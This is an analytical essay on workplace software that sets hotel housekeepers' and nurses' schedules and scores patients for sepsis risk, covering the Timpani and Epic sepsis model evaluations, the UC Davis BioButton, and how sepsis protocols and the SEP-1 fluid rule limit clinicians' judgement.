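Marriott's housekeepers made a similar complaint some years earlier. Fortune's *When Tech And Labor Collide* describes them going back and forth between floors while leaving messy rooms just down the hall. Amadeus, which makes a housekeeping app, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that each hotel can adapt the app to its needs and that the company offers to send people to help. If so, managers could fix some of these problems by changing the settings.

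Managers have good reasons to want a central system. Reception staff need to know which rooms are ready, and a record can protect workers as well as expose them. At the hotel in the 2025 study, a guest reported a missing suitcase after staff had moved his luggage. The front office manager used the app to find out who had handled the request, and that worker said he had moved everything. The guest then found the suitcase in the boot of his own car.

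### Timpani and the nurses' schedules

HCA introduced Timpani at nine sites in 2023 and now uses it in more than 130 hospitals. HCA Healthcare (2025) says that it has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours and helps ensure the right mix of experience on each shift. The older methods were laborious. UCHealth's *Making scheduling easier, more flexible for RNs and managers* describes how some managers at that hospital system pinned up a printed spreadsheet for as many as 125 staff to fill in, and someone then had to copy the entries into a computer.

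*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is much less favourable. Wells and Park wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre that openly criticises the AI industry, and they describe the spread of these tools as an "experimental push by AI firms". The report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the schedule.

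El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes the evidence behind the report. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has protested against HCA's partnership with Palantir. Nurses said Timpani had given them six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift badly understaffed.

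A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change a schedule once Timpani had published it. He said a team in Nashville controlled the scheduling, and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. It also objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effects.

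HCA is right that 16 volunteers cannot show how often something happens, and Wells and Park accept this. But Luke may still have described his own hospital correctly. His account and HCA's could both be true if, for example, a director has permission to change the schedule but is not there at night, or if nobody has told the ward whom to ask. HCA could help settle this by releasing figures on how many schedules local leaders changed after they were published, and how long each change took.

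The manager's review before publication may not be much of a safeguard either. Becker's Hospital Review reported from a presentation by two HCA leaders at a 2023 Palantir customer event that the tool had cut the time needed to make schedules from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. On a hypothetical unit with 40 nurses working 12 shifts each, a manager who spent that whole hour on review would have 7.5 seconds per shift. She could still catch an obvious gap, but she would struggle to notice that four nurses on a Sunday night were all new.

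Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a leader in the same union, described similar shifts. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, says that all four of her colleagues on some recent shifts were junior, and that she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided the others through milder cases. Timpani's inputs include nurses' skills and experience, so missing data alone probably doesn't explain these shifts. Timpani's objective may give experience too little weight, or the hospital may have too few experienced nurses.

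Retzloff also said that she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and received different ones more than half the time. HCA says that its nurses get 98% of their shift preferences, a rate at which she would have been refused about one. She may be an unusual case, or HCA may count broader preferences, such as working days rather than nights. A ward can also score well on this measure while being short of staff.

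*HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (WUSF, 2026) reports a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. Respondents said it made shifts more likely to be understaffed or to have the wrong mix of skills. An emergency nurse in Sarasota told WUSF that her department now starts the day with fewer staff. She said agency nurses fill partial shifts when they are not needed, leaving gaps at the busiest hours. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

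None of this evidence separates the effects of the software from those of the staffing budget. If HCA decided to employ fewer nurses per patient, a manager scheduling by hand would also have to staff shifts thinly. The Sarasota nurse dates the decline to Timpani's arrival, which suggests the software was responsible, but HCA could have changed its staffing targets at the same time. Comparing each hospital's staffing records and patient numbers from before and after Timpani's introduction would be much more informative than either side's survey or statement.

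### Knowledge without authority

In both the hotel and hospital complaints, the software's objective leaves out or underweights something that staff can see, and those staff have no authority to change the plan. A housekeeper knows that the room next door is empty and that her next assignment is five floors away. If Luke is right, he cannot change his ward's schedule, and the team in Nashville that can change it cannot see the ward.

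Better data would solve only part of this. Even if a hotel added travel time and days since the last clean to its app, housekeepers would still find trashed rooms or empty linen cupboards that nobody had recorded. Someone on shift must be able and willing to change the plan. In a Black Book Research survey of 202 nurses, reported in TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 56% said managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context. Managers who do this may never change the plan, even when they have the authority to.

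### Giving staff the right to change the plan

Hotel unions have made the most progress on this issue. In late 2022 the Culinary Union reached agreements with major employers on the Las Vegas Strip. According to Marketplace, a software feature now mostly keeps housekeepers near their stations, and they can clean their assigned rooms in any order. They may also clean a vacant room that is not on their list. Hotel unions in other cities have since used the Las Vegas wording as a starting point for negotiations.

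Spektor and colleagues saw a similar right in use during a three-day visit in May 2023 to a unionised West Coast hotel, where they interviewed 60 people. The app had no direct setting that let housekeepers choose the order of their rooms, so the hotel gave every room the same priority. A housekeeper could then press "come back later" until she reached the room she wanted, and the union contract protected her right to do so. Experienced housekeepers used this to plan their routes and respond to guests. The arrangement required no new software, which makes it harder for other hotels to call it impractical.

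The same hotel also had a person assign the extra tasks that arose during the day, which most hotels leave to the app. The dispatcher knew all 38 housekeepers on duty by voice, knew their seniority and sections, and kept track of each woman's workload in her head. Her knowledge made the assignments fairer, but relying on her also created a bottleneck. She worked across several systems on a single screen while the phone rang constantly, and some staff complained that dispatching was slow and that their requests went unanswered. A hotel that copies this arrangement should give the dispatcher enough help, or housekeepers will walk less but spend the time saved waiting for their next room.

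In the 2023 study, housekeepers proposed a button for refusing work but dropped the idea when they saw the prototype, because they feared that using it could cost them their jobs. One woman also pointed out that someone else would have to do any work she refused. Another participant suggested limiting the supervisor instead. The resulting prototype disabled the supervisor's "assign room" button once a housekeeper had reached the maximum in her union contract, so she did not have to refuse work or file a grievance afterwards.

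Some hospitals leave the final decision to someone on the unit. At UCSF Health's infusion centres in San Francisco, where patients receive drugs through a drip, software suggests which nurse should take which patient, and the charge nurse can accept or reject the suggestion. In TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, the centres' director of nursing credits the tool with lower burnout and higher satisfaction. She does not compare them with centres that lack the software, and any benefit could come mostly from more even workloads rather than from the charge nurse's right to reject suggestions.

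The American Nurses Association's *Innovation in nurse scheduling* describes a tool that builds each schedule around nurses' preferences. Its developers report that satisfaction with the schedule improved by 56% and perceived bias fell by 30%. These figures measure how nurses felt about their schedules, not how patients fared. The Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding a national survey of housekeepers, describes research on how hotels' automated systems affect their jobs as limited.

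The nurses' union wants HCA to stop using Timpani altogether. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that contract talks are beginning at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where the union represents nurses. A smaller demand would be a contract clause naming someone on every shift who can change the schedule. HCA would find that hard to refuse, since it says its local leaders already have that power.

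## What sepsis and deterioration scores leave out

Once nurses are on shift, other software scores their patients. A sepsis score estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, and a deterioration score covers a wider set of emergencies, such as cardiac arrest. Nurses complain, much as the housekeepers do about their room lists, that the software uses only what has been recorded on a computer, and that much of what worries them about a patient is never recorded.

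### From the record to the alert

A developer starts with the records of past patients and labels those who had sepsis. Software then finds which combinations of data tended to come before it. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of an electronic record system that the American company Epic sells to hospitals. Its first version used a form of logistic regression, a standard way of turning many measurements into one probability:

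p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item from the record, such as heart rate, and each b is a weight learned from past patients. A patient whose z is −3 has a probability of about 5%. If a worrying laboratory result adds 1 to z, the probability rises to about 12%.

The second version replaces this sum with a large set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the data. It uses 66 features and gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Each health system sets the threshold score for an alert.

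University of Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh described the score from the sepsis model's first version as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The second version's score only ranks patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At the hospitals they studied, no threshold gave a positive predictive value (PPV) above 50%.

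### What the record lacks

The second version draws on age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication, procedures and assessments that nurses enter in set fields. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that such models still lack information on how a patient walks or answers questions. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who objected to the alert about her leukaemia patient, said a patient's skin sometimes looks or feels wrong to her. Mottled skin can mean poor circulation, and a slow or muddled answer can be an early sign that an infection is affecting the brain.

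Some of these signs reach the record, but often in free text. Dutta and colleagues write that language models could extract information such as altered mental status from doctors' and nurses' notes, and researchers have begun building sepsis models that do this. That would let scores use more of what staff notice, although a busy nurse may not write the note until an hour after she noticed the problem.

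Laboratory results take time too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four American health systems met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a complete blood count available. Staff had to recognise sepsis in those patients without a reliable score.

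The patient record partly reflects what staff suspect, because they order tests and drugs based on those suspicions. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could therefore raise the score and receive an alert for the condition she already suspected.

Researchers can test for this by discarding every score produced after treatment began. They usually summarise a model's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the first Epic model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Dutta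 and colleagues report that the AUROC in that research fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic developed and validated its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

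They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. The table is worked out from the totals that Wong and colleagues published.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% (843 / 2,552) and specificity was 83% (29,775 / 35,903). The positive predictive value was about 12% (843 / 6,971), so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An accompanying editorial by Habib (2021) gives the same percentages.

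Doctors already knew about many of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. This ratio is probably the fairest measure of what the software could have added at that threshold.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can. The company said that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

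The objection about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more than the two-thirds of cases already missed. Changing the threshold also could not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because a hospital might reasonably accept thousands of false alerts if earlier antibiotics would have saved several of them. However, the study did not test whether alerts changed anyone's treatment.

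Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise. A model trained that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which is of little use for the cases they miss.

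In 2023 another study found that Epic's sepsis model often flagged sepsis long after clinicians had acted on their suspicion. This time Epic said the researchers' threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Both of Epic's complaints could be fair, since the studies used different thresholds. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know its sensitivity and alert load at the same threshold.

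The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions, and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Beebe's objection to the alert about her leukaemia patient fits that pattern, whichever product issued it.

Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study that favours the model. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert using it. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

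### What changed in the second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' records, and its developers addressed several of the earlier criticisms. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, so the 2021 findings are still relevant.

In a 2025 evaluation that Dutta and colleagues cite, Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions in an emergency department and found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one. Three more evaluations followed in 2026.

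| Evaluation | Setting | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 encounters, four health systems, alerts live | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 encounters, Mass General Brigham, silent | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 hospitalisations, Tufts Medicine, silent, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which ran in the background on the same patients at the four health systems and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7 to 14% at the same sensitivity. Even so, at least 74% of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get a very different number of alerts.

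The second version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC held up when the researchers excluded scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores recorded before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The second version worked best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone's readings are abnormal and the seriously ill are harder to pick out.

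All three evaluations in the table relied mainly on a definition of sepsis that requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A live alert could prompt a doctor to order them, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their sites did not rise after the new version went live. The two silent evaluations avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. None of the three could count patients whose sepsis was never treated, and none measured whether patients fared better.

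### Missed cases and alert load on a ward of 100

A ward can choose its threshold, and Dutta and colleagues give results for one realistic choice, 18. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, this threshold flagged 69% of those with sepsis and 36% of all patients. The middle row of the table applies those figures to 100 patients. The other two rows are invented but show roughly what a model of similar quality would do.

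| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sepsis caught | Sepsis missed | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 29% |
| Middle (18) | 36 | 7 | 3 | 29 | 19% |
| Low | 66 | 9 | 1 | 57 | 14% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds three more patients and adds 19 false alerts, about six for each extra patient. Lowering it from middle to low finds two more patients and adds 28 false alerts, or 14 for each. The PPV at the low threshold does not show this increase, because it averages the easy cases with the hard ones. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, assessments take 2 hours 20 minutes at the high threshold, 6 hours at the middle one and 11 hours at the low one, before any treatment the protocol requires.

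The table assumes one alert per patient. With a new score every 15 minutes, 100 patients generate 9,600 scores a day. Wong and colleagues found that 4 to 6% of scores not followed by sepsis within 12 hours were above the threshold. At 5%, the ward would have about 480 of these false positives every day, many of them for the same few patients. Staff stop responding to alerts at much lower volumes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the first Epic model's alerts in 2023.

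Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of muting, and an eight-hour version substantially reduced alerts in their simulation. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 when they judged every score separately, rather than only the highest one in each stay. They think patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and muting then blocks the true one. A hospital could let a second alert through if the score kept rising, though neither group tested that.

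Changing the threshold or muting alerts only trades one kind of error for another. To catch the three patients missed at the middle threshold without flagging dozens more, the ward needs information that the score doesn't include, some of which anyone can get by talking to the patient.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto who also serves on the hospital's rapid-response team, estimated that about half of the central monitoring team's alerts are false. He complains that checking every alert takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser gave no false-alert rate, but told Scientific American that its tools support clinicians, that decisions remain with care teams, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

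If Mitchell's estimate is right, Kaiser's alerts are much more precise than Epic's second version was in any of the 2026 evaluations. This may be because the central team screens out weak alerts before passing them on, or because Mitchell counts an alert as true when it leads him to a problem other than sepsis. His complaint could still be justified at a PPV of 50%, because PPV doesn't measure how many alerts there are or how short-staffed the unit is.

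### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), the usual example of a sepsis alert that staff accept. Over two years at five hospitals, it issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers identified afterwards.

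The 38% is based on what clinicians concluded after seeing the alert, so it is not directly comparable with the PPVs for Epic's model. About 8,040 of the 31,591 alerts (25%) were correct by the researchers' own count of cases, assuming one alert per patient. That is close to the highest PPV among the four systems in the evaluation of Epic's second version.

Clinicians may accept the system partly because of when it alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. An emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". At clinicians' request, the developers delayed each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that whoever responded would have something to check at the bedside. The interviewees welcomed this change, although it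 shortens the warning time. However, they were few, and Bayesian Health is among the paper's listed affiliations.

Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a median time to first antibiotic order almost two hours shorter than other flagged patients with sepsis. Clinicians had dismissed the other patients' alerts, confirmed them later or never addressed them, as Smith explains in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. Mortality was also 18.7% lower in the promptly confirmed group, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

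That comparison doesn't show that TREWS caused the difference. Every patient in it had an alert, so it compares quick responses with slow ones and includes no hospitals without the system. A doctor who confirms sepsis is usually about to order antibiotics, and one who dismisses the alert has decided not to, so the way the groups were defined probably accounts for some of the time saved.

The groups probably differed in other ways. Suppose two patients set off alerts at 2 pm. One has a high fever and an infected wound, and the doctor confirms sepsis within minutes. The other is vaguely unwell, and the doctor waits for results until the evening. The first patient would have had antibiotics sooner than the second even without the software. The researchers adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity, but they could use only what was in the record, which tends to leave out how obviously ill a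 patient looked to the doctor. Freethink suggests that a late response may also come from an overstretched team, whose patients could do worse with or without an alert.

Randomisation deals with most of these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes a trial at one centre in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is much better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, although the gain was modest and came from another system in another country.

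### The BioButton at UC Davis

A hospital can also try to improve a score by collecting more data. Nurses on many wards take vital signs only every four to eight hours. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, presents the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, as a way to fill those gaps. It continuously measures heart rate, temperature and breathing.

UC Davis Health introduced BioIntelliSense's monitoring device in 2023 for patients having bone marrow transplants or treatment for cancer and blood disorders. In its launch announcement, BioIntelliSense (2023) said the device would monitor for subtle changes in vital signs. Beebe, who worked on the unit and represented its nurses' union, told Scientific American that the alerts gave little detail about the changes they flagged, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. Before the launch, nurses had asked how the device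 would perform on different body types and how fast they had to respond, but she said managers had few clear answers.

Patients on the unit were at particular risk of haemorrhagic stroke, in which a blood vessel in the brain bleeds, and managers told nurses that the device could help detect it early. Beebe thought the device measured the wrong things. The first signs may be that a patient is hard to rouse, slurs their speech or loses their balance, because the bleeding has damaged or is pressing on the parts of the brain that control alertness, speech or balance. Heart rate and breathing may not change much until rising pressure in the skull affects the brainstem, which controls them, and by then the patient may be close to death. Measuring them every minute instead of every four hours would reveal that change sooner, but it would still be a late sign.

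UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that it had tested the device alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage. Neither gave figures, so other hospitals cannot tell how often nurses noticed problems first, or by how long.

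## How a protocol turns an alert into an order

The BioButton's alerts often left nurses at UC Davis unsure what to do next. At St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a sepsis alert caused nearly the opposite problem, because a protocol already specified what the nurse should do.

### Adam Hart's refusal

Adam Hart, a nurse at the hospital for 14 years, described the case to Scientific American. He was helping out in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

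When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were not keeping up. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart is the only source for this account. Scientific American dates the incident only to "a few years ago", and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis or what happened to her afterwards, so readers cannot tell whether the fluids would have harmed her.

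The alert may well have been right. Dangerously low blood pressure is a good reason to suspect sepsis, and a charge nurse with a paper protocol might have given the same instruction. The software probably mattered because it prompted the instruction before Hart had examined the patient and gave the charge nurse a reason to stand by it after he objected.

The physician's order also departed from the current edition of the main international guideline on sepsis, which the Society of Critical Care Medicine co-publishes. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests starting with fluid when sepsis lowers blood pressure, and recommends norepinephrine over dopamine as the first drug for septic shock. The physician may have had good reasons for both choices, but a protocol that allowed no departures would have ruled out the physician's judgement as well as Hart's.

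### The 30 ml/kg rule

American hospitals have a strong incentive to write their sepsis protocols around SEP-1, a quality measure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people. As the sepsis researcher Chanu Rhee summarises it in Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023), clinicians must measure lactate, draw blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of a patient meeting the CMS definition of sepsis. If the patient has low blood pressure or lactic acidosis, they must also give at least 30 ml of crystalloid (a salt solution such as saline) per kilogram of body weight.

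For a 70 kg patient, that is 70 × 30 = 2,100 ml, or 2.1 litres. Healthy kidneys can pass the surplus as urine over the following hours. A patient whose kidneys have failed passes little or none, so the fluid stays in the body until dialysis removes it. Sepsis also makes blood vessels leakier, so some of the fluid can seep into the lungs, where it interferes with breathing.

SEP-1 covers adults with a diagnosis code for sepsis, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0500*, so it does not require fluids for every patient an alert flags. But reviewers check the records afterwards, so staff at the bedside cannot yet know which patients will count. In an example from CMS's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), a triage nurse noted at 4 pm that a patient's family suspected a urinary infection, and a doctor recorded a suspected infection at 5.53 pm. The nurse's note can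 count as the first evidence of infection, so the time limit for antibiotics may start before any doctor has considered sepsis. A hospital that wants to be sure of meeting that limit has a reason to start everything at the first alert.

Until the end of 2021, the measure specified 30 ml/kg of fluid without the present exceptions, and ICD10monitor's *Important Update* describes a worry that doctors would overload patients with heart or kidney failure to avoid failing it. CMS has since become much more flexible, and now names end-stage renal disease as a compelling reason to give less. CMS's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) and the 2025 guidance contain many worked examples.

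| What the doctor records | How CMS treats it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ml for an 80 kg patient, "due to CKD" (chronic kidney disease) | The target falls from 2,400 ml to 1,000 ml |
| 250 ml, "due to pneumonia" | The target falls to 250 ml |
| 0 ml, "due to overload" | The target stays at 30 ml/kg, and the case fails |
| No fluids, because clinical evidence shows the patient would not respond to them | The case drops out of the measure |

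Only a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant can document the exception, so a registered nurse such as Hart cannot. If reviewers had included his patient in SEP-1, the physician's decision to give no fluid could have counted as a failure or been excluded from the measure, depending on how the physician worded the note.

These details come from the 2024 and 2025 rules. A newer version, 5.18a, may differ; CMS's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) announced a session on it in May.

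### What protocols achieve

Without a protocol, a nurse who suspects sepsis has to find a doctor, wait for an examination and then wait for each order. A protocol lets the nurse start treatment at once. It also gives a patient who arrives at 3 am, when a junior doctor is on duty, the same basic treatment as one who arrives on a weekday morning. Hospitals that already treat sepsis quickly have less to gain.

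The evidence broadly fits that expectation. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guideline (Prescott et al., 2026) reviews studies of "code sepsis" protocols, in which a positive screen brings a team to the bedside. Several found faster antibiotics or lower mortality, while others found no difference. The panel suggests using such a protocol but rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

The best result comes from a stepped-wedge trial of 60,055 patients, in which units switched from usual care to the new system at different times, in random order. An electronic alert, combined with staff education and feedback, reduced the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The alert used qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. In a separate comparison using ambulance records, qSOFA detected only 23% of sepsis cases.

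The score misses so many cases that accurate diagnosis probably does not explain the lives saved. The alert prompted nurses and physicians to assess the patient, and mortality also fell among patients without sepsis, presumably because the assessments uncovered other problems. The alert's effect cannot be separated from that of the education and feedback, but the trial still supports using an alert to bring someone to the bedside. It is much weaker evidence for using one to start a fixed treatment. SCCM similarly rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for sepsis screening and very low for standard treatment procedures.

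Trials of detailed treatment protocols have been less encouraging. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes an influential trial by Rivers, in which staff gave 500 ml of fluid every half hour until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reached a target. Patients on the protocol received 5 litres in the first six hours, compared with 3.5 litres under standard care, and significantly fewer died. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign adopted the approach, but three large multicentre randomised trials, ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, later found no benefit from it.

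Usual care had probably improved in the meantime. Patients in the three later trials had already received about 30 ml/kg of fluid on average before researchers assigned them to a group. The trials therefore suggest that a detailed protocol adds little to staff's judgement once they have recognised sepsis and started treatment. They do not show what happens where staff recognise sepsis or start treatment late.

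### How good is the evidence for 2.1 litres?

*Fluids in sepsis* explains that the 30 ml/kg figure comes largely from that average. Doctors had presumably adjusted the volume for each patient, and the average then became a recommended minimum for everyone. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that no trial has compared different initial volumes. Their recommendation is conditional, with low certainty, and they ask clinicians to consider each patient's characteristics.

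European specialists interpret the evidence differently from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which suggests initially giving "at least" 30 ml/kg of fluid, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests "up to" that amount.

Several trials have tested giving less fluid after treatment has begun. The largest, CLOVERS, enrolled 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis at 60 American centres and randomly assigned them to a restrictive or liberal fluid strategy for 24 hours. The restrictive group received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, with extra fluid only as a rescue treatment. The liberal group received fluid first. *Fluid Resuscitation in Septic Patients* describes two smaller trials, by Corl and colleagues and by the REFACED group, that compared restricted fluids with usual care.

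| Trial | Reduction in fluid | Deaths, restricted fluids | Deaths, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVERS | 2,134 ml | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Corl and colleagues | 586 ml (47%) | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| REFACED | 58% | 14.8% | 16.1% |

CLOVERS counted deaths before discharge home by day 90, and the other two counted deaths within 30 days. None of the differences was statistically significant. The CLOVERS result is compatible with about four fewer deaths per 100 patients under the restrictive strategy, or about three more. Patients in CLOVERS had received at least a litre of fluid before joining, so the trial cannot show whether the first litre helps.

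Even the liberal-fluid group in CLOVERS received more individual attention than an automatic order provides. According to *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, the protocol recommended one litre, then a clinical reassessment, and a second litre only if the patient still needed it.

The evidence conflicts for patients like Hart's. *Advances in resuscitation and deresuscitation* reports that among 196 CLOVERS patients with advanced chronic kidney disease, fewer died under the restrictive strategy. But Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which patients, including those with end-stage kidney disease, were more likely to die if they did not receive 30 ml/kg within three hours.

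Both findings have weaknesses. The CLOVERS analysis of kidney patients was planned after the trial, and a large difference in a group of 196 can arise by chance. In the retrospective study, doctors may have held back fluid from the patients who already looked least likely to survive. The CLOVERS analysis is somewhat more persuasive because it started from randomised groups, but it does not justify withholding all fluid from everyone on dialysis. Hart had good grounds to stop and ask for a decision, though the charge nurse also had some reason to think fluid might help.

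The trials suggest that two litres more or less makes little difference to the average patient. If so, a hospital loses little by letting clinicians adjust the volume, and patients with failing kidneys or hearts may benefit a lot.

### Four sources of rigidity

A protocol may be rigid simply because its writers left out the exceptions. If it moves straight from "sepsis alert" to "start fluids", a nurse who objects has no written exception to cite. The remedy is to check for exclusions before the order goes out. Software can search the record for dialysis, kidney failure or heart failure, and send those cases to a doctor. It can also check for low blood pressure or raised lactate, because the guideline does not suggest 30 ml/kg of fluid for patients who have neither, and most patients flagged by a sepsis score do not have sepsis.

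An exclusion check might not have helped Hart's patient. She had just arrived by ambulance, and the hospital may have had no record of her kidney disease, which Hart discovered by looking at her. The protocol therefore also needs a short bedside check that the nurse must complete before starting the fluid, with questions such as whether the patient is on dialysis or already struggling to breathe.

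Sometimes the policy allows exceptions but the ordering software has no place for them. A doctor who wants to give less must then work around the default dose and explain why in a separate note, and a tired doctor may accept the default instead. CMS accepts the smaller volume only if a single note or order contains both the volume and the reason, so a doctor can make a sound decision and still fail the measure.

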